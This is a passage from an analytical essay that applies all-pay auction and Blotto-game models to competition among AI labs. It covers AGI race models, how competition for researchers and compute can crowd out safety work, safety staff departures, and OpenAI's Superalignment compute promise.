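A third lab that values the prize at less than 60 never bids. If the third lab also values it at 60, there are again many equilibria, but total spending now differs between them. Baye and colleagues' formulas give a total of about 46.4 when the two weaker labs behave alike and 48 when one of them stays out. An extra challenger can therefore slightly reduce total spending.

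These results assume that each lab knows exactly how much its rivals value the prize. Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, drops this assumption for two bidders, each of whom knows only the distribution of the other's value. If the bidders start out equal and one becomes slightly stronger, both spend more, the opposite of the result for known values. This reversal occurs however little uncertainty there is, provided that any value down to zero remains possible. When one lab is very much stronger, both models predict that the weaker lab spends almost nothing. So the prediction that one lab's lead reduces spending is reliable only when the lead is large.

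### Naudé and Dimitri's race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could match human intelligence on any kind of problem. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, treat its invention as a prize that at most one team can win and that every team pays to pursue. They call their model an all-pay contest, but the team that invests most is not certain to win. If team i invests x_i and its rival invests x_j, team i wins with probability

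p_i = a_i·x_i / (b_i + x_i + x_j).

This is a Tullock contest with a decisiveness of 1 and two added terms. The term a_i is the highest chance of success that team i's technology allows, and b_i measures how difficult the research is for that team. Because of these terms, neither team may succeed.

Naudé and Dimitri assume that each team maximises its chance of winning, as long as it expects at least to break even. With a prize worth 1 and a cost of c_i per unit invested, a team breaks even when a_i/(b_i + x_i + x_j) is at least c_i. Rearranging this gives

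x_i + x_j ≤ a_i/c_i − b_i.

The right-hand side is the team's "competition coefficient", ρ_i. Each team wants to invest until the two teams' combined investment reaches its own coefficient. The team with the higher coefficient can therefore push the total past the point where its rival breaks even, and the rival invests nothing.

For example, suppose the prize is worth 100, each unit of investment costs 1, and b is 10 for both teams. Team 1's maximum chance of success is 50%, and team 2's is 45%, so their coefficients are 40 and 35. Team 1 invests 40, wins 40% of the time and breaks even on average. Nobody invents AGI the other 60% of the time. Team 2 would lose, on average, at least a tenth of anything it invested.

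The result extends to any number of teams. Only those with the highest coefficient invest, and if several are tied, they can divide the investment between them in any way. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that few teams will ever compete for AGI. They find this reassuring, because in an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, danger increases with the number of teams.

However, the result depends heavily on what the teams want. Naudé and Dimitri also consider a stronger team that maximises profit while the weaker one still maximises its chance of winning. In the example, the stronger team (team 1) then invests only 4.5 and the weaker team (team 2) invests 30.5. (The paper's literature review reverses the effect of the stronger team's goal, but its second proposition is clear.) If both teams maximise profit, a case the paper doesn't consider, the same formulas give investments of about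 11.7 and 9.5. Both teams then compete, and together they invest about half as much as team 1 did alone. The prediction that only the strongest take part therefore applies to organisations that would spend all of their expected return on winning.

The paper then adds an intermediate prize for an advanced AI system that falls short of AGI. Both teams can win this prize, and each team's chance of winning it also rises with investment. The extra reward raises each team's coefficient. If the intermediate prize is worth 20 and team 1 has at most a 50% chance of winning it, team 1's coefficient rises from 40 to 50, and it invests 50.

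Its chance of inventing AGI rises as well, from 40% to about 42%. The paper's formula would give 50%, but that figure also includes the expected value of the intermediate prize. In the auction with several prizes, dividing a fixed sum differently left total spending unchanged, but here spending rises because the intermediate prize adds to the sum.

Naudé and Dimitri discuss four policies:

- A government could offer an intermediate prize, to encourage higher-quality research and raise the investment needed to compete.
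- It could buy AI innovation through public procurement, write safety constraints into the contracts and have companies cooperate.
- It could tax the winner at a rate that depends on how "unfriendly" its AGI is, from nothing for the most desirable system to 100% for the worst.
- It could change patent law, to limit the advantage that the first AGI would give its owner through its own inventions.

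In the example, an expected tax of 50% would reduce team 1's investment from 40 to 15, and a tax of 80% or more would end it. The intermediate prize instead increases investment and makes AGI more likely, which, as the paper acknowledges, makes public control more urgent.

The argument that the prize would nevertheless improve safety assumes that more investment produces a better and friendlier AGI. Nothing in the equations supports this. Each team chooses only how much to invest, and investment affects only its chance of success. The tax depends on friendliness, but no team can make its system friendlier. The model also leaves out accidents and harm to people outside the race.

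The model leaves little room for safety spending. Suppose team 1 must also pay for safety work that doesn't help it win. A team that cares only about winning would spend nothing on this. If its owners insisted on spending 2, it could afford to invest about 37.5 in the race and would still keep team 2 out. If they insisted on spending 4, it could afford only about 34.9, just below team 2's coefficient of 35. Team 2 would then enter, team 1 could no longer break even, and in the only equilibrium team 2 would invest 35 alone. This result depends on the teams having already committed every dollar they could expect to earn, which makes the break-even condition a binding budget.

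### When competition crowds out safety

According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), competitive pressure systematically undermines investment in safety when speed brings a decisive advantage, and AI development increasingly resembles a winner-take-all contest. The all-pay auction can test whether a winner-take-all contest is enough to undermine safety investment, although Baye and colleagues didn't use it that way.

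Suppose a lab bids x in the race and spends s on safety. Safety brings it a benefit B(s) that doesn't depend on who wins, such as lower legal liability for products it already sells. Its expected payoff is

(expected prize from bidding x) − x + B(s) − s.

The race and safety appear in separate terms, so the lab should increase its safety spending until the last unit brings a benefit of 1, regardless of its bid or the size of the prize. If the benefit of spending s is 8√s, for example, the lab spends 16 whether the prize is 100 or 1,000, and under both winner-take-all and Borda scoring.

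The result can hold even when safety slows the lab down. Suppose each unit of safety work delays the lab by as much as one unit of race spending would speed it up. The lab can then make up the delay by spending one more unit on the race, so each unit of safety costs it 2 instead of 1. It therefore cuts its safety spending from 16 to 4, regardless of the size of the prize or the scoring rule. Only a lab that spends nothing on the race would spend more than 4 on safety, because it has no delay to make up.

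So a winner-take-all prize doesn't reduce safety effort by itself. For competition to crowd out safety, something has to connect the two decisions.

The most obvious connection between race spending and safety spending is a binding budget. With a prize of 100, no delay and no budget limit, each of five labs would spend an average of 20 on the race and 16 on safety. If each lab has only 20 in total, spending more on safety means spending less on the race. In equilibrium, the return on a unit of race spending is the lab's average prize, 20, divided by its average race spending. The lab balances this return against the benefit of safety and spends about 6.9 on safety. If the prize doubles to 200, safety spending falls to about 2.9. The scoring rule doesn't affect these averages as long as the total value of the prizes stays the same.

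Even a rich company can face a budget of this kind for compute, because installing more chips takes time. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), a lab divides all its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Gan holds the safety share fixed in the main analysis, so extra capability research takes compute from customers and not from safety. A binding budget therefore forces a lab to give something up, but what it gives up depends on its other uses for the resource.

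Competition for scarce inputs can have the same effect even when no lab is short of money. Suppose there are 180 researchers, each of whom costs 1, and five labs employ 100 of them on capability and 80 on safety. If the prize doubles from 100 to 200 and the benefit from safety stays the same, the labs bid up the price of researchers by about 42%, and each lab's safety staff falls from 16 to about 8. Every lab could still afford its old safety team but no longer wants to keep it at the new price. This assumes that the same people can do either job and that labs pay for researchers whether or not they win the race, which may not match how labs actually hire.

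Safety can also raise the cost of every unit of progress, for example when each new version of a model has to pass the same lengthy tests. A lab that does more capability work then has to spend more to make up for the delay, so the size of the prize matters. Suppose two labs compete for a prize of 100 and publicly choose whether to adopt tests that make progress two thirds more expensive. A lab that adopts them competes as if the prize were worth only 60. If both labs make the same choice, both expect zero profit. If only one adopts the tests, the other expects a profit of 40.

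Now suppose the tests are worth 60 to each lab for reasons unrelated to the race. When the prize is 100, both labs adopt them, because a lab that dropped them alone would earn only 40 from the race. When the prize is 200, it would earn 80, so one lab drops them. The other keeps them because it would earn nothing from the race if it dropped them too. This exact split depends on each lab knowing what the prize is worth to the other, because with private information even equal labs would expect some profit from the race.

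Finally, the benefits of safety may go only to the winner, for instance if safety work matters only for the system that reaches AGI first. A lab then multiplies the benefit by its chance of winning, so each lab puts less effort into safety when there are more competitors. With the benefit of 8√s, a lab that was certain to win would spend 16 on safety, a lab with an even chance would spend 4, and one of five equal labs would spend 0.64.

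A larger prize doesn't necessarily make this worse, because it gives labs more reason to invest in safety if safety protects the prize itself. Under Naudé and Dimitri's tax, safety work would let the winner keep more of the prize if labs could influence how friendly their systems were. The incentive would be strongest for the lab most likely to win and very weak for a lab that was far behind.

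## Hiring AI researchers since 2025

Treating researchers as a fixed group who can work on either capability or safety is a simplification, but the group at the top of the field is small. In 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article from the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, a recruiter called York estimated that about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training a model. A ByteDance HR employee said the company's 2024 list of core researchers to pursue had a few hundred names. Few people can join this group quickly, because only a few companies have enough compute for people to learn the work.

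### Offers, moves and retention

Meta began the current round of bidding in mid-2025. It paid about $14 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new superintelligence unit. Meta also got shares for that money, so the price is a poor guide to what it would pay for one person.

The best-known pay figure from that summer came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that only a few senior leaders could get offers of that size, and that Altman had failed to mention OpenAI's own counter-offers. Neither company published a contract. Altman also said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted, but within weeks Meta had hired several OpenAI researchers, including Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT,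 whom it made chief scientist of the new unit.

By 2026 senior people were moving between labs in several directions. Google lost two in one week in June, as Southern reported in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (2026). Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, known for AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, left for Anthropic.

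China has a similar market. In Tech星球's *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026), the journalist Ren Xueyun counted more than 100 moves by senior AI staff in a year and called the count incomplete. Nearly 70 people left Seed, the team that builds ByteDance's main models. About 30 of them joined Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). A recruiter told Ren that ByteDance's staff losses look dramatic partly because its AI workforce is so large.

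Pay figures for China differ widely. Ren's article puts top pay at 20 million yuan a year, or about $2.8 million, while 智能涌现 reports packages above 100 million yuan for a handful of people at each company. Both articles rely on recruiters and employees, many of them anonymous. The claim that pay rose quickly is safer than either figure, because recruiters and employees agree on it.

The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It used outside career data rather than company records. SignalFire published the estimates before Meta's summer offers, so they provide a baseline but can't measure the offers' effect.

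### Who pays for a failed bid

A lab loses almost nothing when a researcher turns down its offer, whereas a losing bidder in an all-pay auction still pays its bid. One algorithm engineer told 36Kr about a friend who refused more than 2 million yuan a year from Seed because another company offered more than 3 million and a higher rank. Seed kept the money and could offer it to someone else.

Most hiring is therefore an ordinary auction, in which only the winner pays. Suppose one lab values a researcher at $10 million and another at $6 million. If they take turns raising their offers, the second drops out at $6 million and the first hires the researcher for about that price. In an all-pay auction, as in the earlier example with values of 100 and 60, the two labs would spend an average of $4.8 million between them, and the loser would not recover its share. If both labs valued the researcher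 at $10 million, total spending would average $10 million in either auction, but in the ordinary auction the winner would pay all of it.

A lab in an ordinary auction has no reason to randomise, because it can bid up to what it thinks a candidate is worth. The mix of very low and very high bids in the equilibria of the Blotto game and the all-pay auction therefore doesn't describe salary offers. The Blotto game also fits badly because a lab that loses one candidate can spend the same money on the next.

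Some recruiting effort does resemble an all-pay bid. According to 智能涌现, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, took eight months to recruit Wu Yonghui, who now leads the company's AI work, and Mark Zuckerberg brought home-made soup to OpenAI researchers he wanted to hire. Executives can't recover that time if the candidate says no. But a failed bid can still benefit the bidder, because a company can learn from people it never hires. The same article describes candidates who reveal in interviews how their current teams train models.

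Retention pay comes closer to an all-pay auction, because an employer often has to raise pay before it knows whom a rival will approach. Suppose a lab has 50 senior researchers and a rival has room for five of them. If the lab gives all 50 an extra $1 million, it spends $10 million for each person the rival could have taken. The rival pays only for the people it hires. OpenAI did something similar in August 2025, when, according to The Verge, it promised special bonuses to about 1,000 researchers and engineers, many of whom presumably had no outside offer.

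How much of this money a lab loses when someone leaves anyway depends on when it pays. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. As Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026), he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his equity vested (became his to keep). The equity Anthropic had promised him therefore cost it nothing. Coxon still holds equity that OpenAI gave him before he left, but only the part meant to make him stay, beyond ordinary pay for his work, counts as a losing bid.

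Delayed vesting makes retention pay more like an ordinary auction, while immediate bonuses make it more like an all-pay auction. When a lab's budget is tight, cash paid to people who might have stayed anyway leaves less for safety staff.

### How bids for capability staff could reach safety teams

Whichever way labs pay, a bidding war over capability researchers makes it more expensive to hire anyone else who could do the same work. The earlier example of five labs and 180 researchers, in which doubling the prize halved the safety staff, assumed that everyone would take the higher-paying job, but many safety researchers would not.

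The table changes only this assumption in the example. Pay was 1 for both kinds of work before the prize doubled. The calculation extends the all-pay model and doesn't come from the published papers.

| Safety researchers who refuse capability work | Safety staff after the prize doubles | Capability pay | Safety pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 60 of 80 | 60 | 1.67 | 1.15 |
| All 80 | 80 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

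If no safety researchers are willing to switch to capability work, the extra competition only raises capability researchers' pay. If some are willing, labs lose safety staff and a pay gap opens between the two groups. Safety researchers who stay for reasons of conscience then earn less than they could in capability work at the same company.

Competition for rank also pushes labs towards hiring capability researchers. Suppose two labs each have ten senior capability researchers. A lab that hires an eleventh from a university leads by one, while a lab that hires one from its rival leads by two, 11 to 9. When only the gap matters, hiring from the rival can be worth twice as much. Hiring a safety researcher from a rival has no such added value unless customers or regulators also rank the labs on safety. Ordinary labour-market competition would raise pay for both kinds of researcher, but competition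 for rank gives labs a reason to overpay capability researchers in particular.

Some evidence supports the first half of this mechanism, in which higher pay spreads beyond the stars. According to an algorithm engineer at a large Chinese company, the pay an ordinary researcher would accept doubled in a year, from above 1 million yuan to above 2 million. Doctoral interns in core teams at ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba can now earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, compared with an average of 10,000 yuan a month two years earlier. The Verge's report on the OpenAI bonuses is more direct evidence. It listed safety among the eligible teams, so competition apparently made OpenAI's safety staff more expensive too.

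None of this shows that safety teams shrank as a result. No frontier lab publishes the data an outsider would need to check: headcounts and pay for both kinds of work over several years, and a record of who moved between them.

The evidence on staffing is mostly about OpenAI, and most of it has explanations other than higher pay elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, estimated in 2024 that the number of people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This was before Meta's recruiting drive. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that he could not speak for everyone who left, but suspected that they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and not ready for the consequences. He also described a "chilling effect" on research about AGI's risks. He did not cite higher pay elsewhere as a reason for the departures.

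Aleksander Mądry is a clearer case of someone moving out of safety work. OpenAI reassigned him from a safety-focused role in 2024, and a former senior employee told Obsolete, in *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, that the move was particularly alarming. But it was a management decision about one person, so it is weak evidence of how the market affects the average researcher.

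Reorganisations make it difficult to count the people working on safety. In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research groups under a new vice president, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left (Stan, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, 2026). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). A merger like this could increase or reduce the number of people working on safety, and an organisation chart wouldn't show which.

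The pool isn't permanently fixed either, because high pay attracts students and researchers move between countries. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* describes a study by the think tank Carnegie China that found China's share of top AI researchers rose from 27.1% in 2022 to 40.6% in 2025, while the US share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%. The number of top researchers in the United States may still have grown, since these figures are shares. The squeeze on safety should be strongest over a year or two, before new people can gain the experience that labs are bidding for.

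### Researchers choose too

Unlike battlefields in the Blotto game, researchers can turn down the highest bid, and they often care who else is on the team. In 2025, Meta hired Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai from OpenAI's Zurich office. The three had earlier moved together from Google DeepMind to OpenAI. The 30 or so people who went from Seed to Tencent may be a larger example, although a determined recruiting campaign could produce the same pattern without anyone following a colleague. When people move as a team, labs are bidding for a group, and one decision can determine who wins several battlefields.

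Trust in the employer can also matter more than money. Coxon gave up his unvested equity and said he was leaving the industry. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He worked on pretraining, as Stanciuc pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), so Anthropic lost a capability researcher over safety.

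Coxon's evidence about current practice is weaker than his posts might suggest. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He was worried about the future, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Coxon had worked at both companies, and his prediction agrees with the models in which safety slows a lab down.

Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) mentions two serving Anthropic employees who publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. Evan Hubinger, one of those who replied, leads the company's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026),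 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building.

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its framework for dangerous capabilities and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. After resigning, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought it needed. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports both his criticism and OpenAI's reply that it doesn't let models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary.

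Robinson's complaint is about how little time safety staff get before a launch. A lab could double its safety staff and still have this problem, so it wouldn't show up in headcount figures. His account therefore supports the idea that speed and safety compete inside a lab, but not the narrower claim that higher salary offers drew safety staff away.

Other departures are harder to interpret because the company initiated them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", while the three accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). According to CNN (2026), OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, earlier that year. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee and that the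 firing was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the discrimination accusation "absolutely false".

Public resignations are also a poor guide to what researchers think, because most people who worry about the race stay. Coxon described an atmosphere "of almost resignation" among his colleagues, who accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as they could. A lab can therefore keep many employees who fear its products without much trouble.

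If enough candidates act on such concerns, competition for staff can increase safety effort. Suppose a lab employs 100 senior researchers, and each would accept $500,000 a year less to work somewhere they considered careful. A reputation for care would save the lab $50 million a year, and it could spend up to that amount earning one. Anthropic has long presented itself as more responsible than other leading labs, and this may have helped it recruit. Like a public safety ranking, though, this incentive rewards a lab only for care that recruits can see, and only to the extent that it appears more careful than its rivals.

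In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, asks researchers who put safety first to quit the frontier labs. He accepts that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but argues that the labs' own safety efforts are not slowing the race enough. His alternative is LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it.

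The 180-researcher example gives a rough idea of what an exodus might do, although Bengio makes no such calculation. Suppose the prize is still 100, everyone can do both kinds of work, and 20 of the 80 safety researchers leave for non-profits. The labs move 8 capability researchers to safety, which leaves 68 people on safety and 92 on capability, and pay rises by about 9%. Including the 20 who left, 88 people now work on safety, up from 80.

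If capability staff can't do safety work, the labs can't replace the safety researchers who leave. Their safety staff falls to 60 and their capability staff stays at 100. The same number of people work on safety as before, but a quarter of them are outside the companies whose models create the risk. Bengio's proposal then depends on whether those 20 can do more good at an organisation like LawZero than they could at a lab with access to its models and compute.

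Departures like Coxon's can slow the race a little while reducing safety staff more than capability staff. If 20 capability researchers leave the industry and the remaining staff can do either job, the labs move some safety staff across to fill some of the gaps, and again end up with 68 people on safety and 92 on capability.

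## Buying and dividing compute

Frontier labs spend more on compute than on staff. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, and figures from the research group Epoch AI imply that some $6.8 billion went on compute. Labs order most of their compute long before they use it, so the contracts they sign in one year limit how much they can divide between capability and safety several years later.

### How labs obtain compute

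OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), they rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta's superintelligence lab use the data centres of their parent companies, which by Epoch AI's estimate own around a third of the world's AI compute. Neither lab gets all of its parent's chips, because Google also rents chips to cloud customers and both parents run other AI products. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, which has built its own data centres and now rents some of their capacity to Anthropic and Google.

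The rental contracts are long and very large. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to deploy AMD chips that will draw about six gigawatts, as Fortune (2025) reported. That is three times the power of everything OpenAI was running at the end of the year. The investment site inter.capital lists three such deals for Anthropic:

- up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's own chips
- about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips, which Broadcom will supply from 2027 to 2031
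- SpaceX's Colossus clusters, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029

Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

Money is probably not the tightest limit on compute at the moment. According to a case study of Anthropic listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. The largest cloud companies expect to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that even this won't buy enough compute to meet demand. Advanced chips need a special kind of memory that only a few manufacturers make, and connecting a new data centre to the grid can take years. In an analysis summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that the amount of text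 the world's chips can process for users grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold.

A lab that needs chips quickly pays extra. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of its revenue, up from 48% the quarter before. According to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), the total included $5 billion of short-term commitments, priced well above multi-year contracts.

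### Unequal budgets that change quickly

Epoch AI estimated how much compute five labs were using in December 2025. It converted every chip into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip.

| Lab | H100 equivalents | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
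| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranking of the labs with the most compute is uncertain, but OpenAI almost certainly had at least twice as much as SpaceXAI, and the central estimates put the ratio at 2.8. At that ratio, in the two-lab equilibrium for unequal budgets, the smaller lab would put no compute into about 65% of battlefields.

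These gaps can close within a year. In 2025, OpenAI's compute budget was about two and a half times Anthropic's. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, but Anthropic has grown faster. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of close to $40 billion. Part of that reflects the high price of short-term capacity, so the gap in chips may be wider than the gap in spending. The Blotto equilibria take budgets as given, which is reasonable for one quarter but not for a year in which one lab quadruples its spending and another triples it.

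### What a lab loses if it falls behind

In an all-pay auction, a losing bidder gets nothing back, and Anthropic's long-term commitments carry some of that risk. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), the registration statement for the company's initial public offering lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers, by contrast, can leave at any time.

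Anthropic could survive a bad year because it has $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's (2026) count in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Suppliers may also share the loss. Dina (2026) reports one such arrangement in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, and a backstop generally moves part of the risk from the buyer to the guarantor.

However, a lab that comes second still has the chips, and it can use them to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that from August to December 2025, when GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship model, the company spent $4 billion on compute to serve its models and took in $6 billion in revenue. OpenAI had other costs too, but its revenue more than covered this compute.

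A lab can also rent its chips to a rival. SpaceXAI had the smallest capacity of the five labs, and SpaceX now collects $15 billion a year from Anthropic. A lab that spends money to win a researcher's loyalty and fails has nothing comparable to sell.

Being able to resell or rent out chips can make labs compete harder for compute. Suppose two labs each value first place at 100, and the loser can recover half of what it spent by renting out its chips. In a two-bidder all-pay auction extended to this case, the average bid is about 61, compared with 50 when the loser recovers nothing. Labs buy more compute because coming second costs less, but both still expect zero profit. The example assumes that someone wants to rent the chips, which is true during a shortage but might not be if several labs had to offer theirs at the same time.

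The SpaceX contract is far from an all-pay bid, because either side can leave with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could walk away from a deal worth up to $45 billion after paying about $3.75 billion more in rent. PitchBook (2026) estimates that leaving in a hurry would cost another $3 billion to $5 billion. The exit clause also lets SpaceX, a direct competitor, take away part of Anthropic's compute, and neither contest model includes a way for one player to cut another's budget.

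A long lease with no exit comes closest to both models, at different times. Signing the lease is like making an all-pay bid, because the lab will owe the rent whether or not it leads. Once the chips are running, the rent no longer affects how the lab uses them, and the lab has a fixed stock to divide, as in the Blotto game.

### One pool of chips

Even a lab with a fixed stock of chips can always use them to serve customers, whereas the Blotto game assumes that a chip kept out of the contest is worth nothing. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes Anthropic's registration statement, which describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use. The filing also states that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Moving a chip into the race therefore costs a lab the revenue that chip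 would have earned from customers.

This price can protect safety work, at least for a time. Suppose five labs have 100 chips each, and each chip can earn 1 by serving customers. The labs also compete in many small contests, with capability contests worth 270 in total and safety contests worth 30. Using a chip in a contest then costs 1 in lost revenue, so the all-pay equilibrium applies. On average, each lab commits 54 chips to capability and 6 to safety, and uses the other 40 to serve customers.

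If the capability rewards rise to 400, the extra chips come entirely from customers, and safety stays at 6. If the rewards rise to 540, no chips are left for customers, the budget binds, and safety falls to about 5.3. In practice, cutting customers' most valuable uses would be expensive, so labs would probably start cutting safety before they stopped serving customers altogether.

More evidence is available on the compute used for research and customers than on the compute used for safety. OpenAI used about three quarters of its compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024 and about half in 2025. Its R&D budget still grew, from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion according to Epoch AI, because total spending rose so quickly. Most of the 2024 R&D compute went to experiments rather than to the final training runs of released models.

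Anthropic devotes more of its compute to research. Epoch AI's 2025 figures are $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for serving customers, or about 60 to 40. Gan calculates from the registration statement that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 73% in the first half of 2026, covers research and model development but also free users and the company's internal use of its models.

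The best figure for safety's share of compute covers one lab for one week. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D compute between 13 and 20 July 2026. If R&D took 73% of the company's compute that week, safety took about 4% of the total. According to Gan, the estimate relied on staff's best efforts to label the work. It can't show whether the share is rising or falling, or how Anthropic compares with its rivals.

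### Who should give up compute for safety

Gan asks where extra safety compute should come from, and models one lab from the point at which AI can automate coding to the point at which it outperforms top human experts. In the baseline this takes 18 months, with 50% of compute used for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Gan assumes a 75% probability of losing control of AI, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

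Taking compute for safety work from customers leaves the pace of research unchanged, while taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability but delays the finished system. That delay is a large loss if customers could use the chips that capability research no longer needs once the system is finished. In the baseline, it is better to take compute only from customers if they could then use more than 63.5% of all compute. Otherwise, some should come from capability research too.

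The answer also depends on how much compute research already uses. Gan assumes diminishing returns, so a lab that devotes most of its chips to research loses less time for each percentage point it gives up. Above a research share of about 64%, the lab should take from capability research whatever compute customers could use. Anthropic's figure of at least 73% is higher than that, but it includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%.

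Raising the safety share from 5% to 14.8% by taking compute from customers lowers the probability of catastrophe in this scenario from 75% to about 58%. Concentrating the extra safety work in the early months, when compute is scarcer but most of the danger is still ahead, lowers it to 51%. If the initial probability is 25%, the same early concentration lowers it to about 14%.

These are a regulator's choices, and a competing lab might choose differently. Gan's model has no active rival, only a limit of 12 months on how late the lab may be. Anthropic's filing calls the company "first and foremost a research lab", and Anthropic apparently sells less computing than its customers would buy. Gan infers that it must value the chips it keeps for research at more than the revenue they would bring in, and that part of this value comes from staying ahead of rivals. If so, rank already affects how the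 company divides its compute, though no published figure separates this motive from ordinary investment in better products.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than humans. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It dissolved the team ten months later.

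For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work, who said that OpenAI never provided anything close to 20%. The team instead received a much smaller allocation in the company's regular compute budget, which managers reset each quarter. Senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between these reviews. Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that it had been "struggling for compute". A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

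OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, publicly thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating" its safety work. Later in 2024 the company said it was still upholding the commitment and had always meant it for safety work across the company, not just for one team. That was at best a generous reading of the original announcement, which had presented the compute and the new team together.

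The wording was open to several readings. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would receive 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. If most of the total was due in the fourth year, even the New Yorker's figure would not have broken the promise by 2024, and nobody could have shown a breach before 2027.

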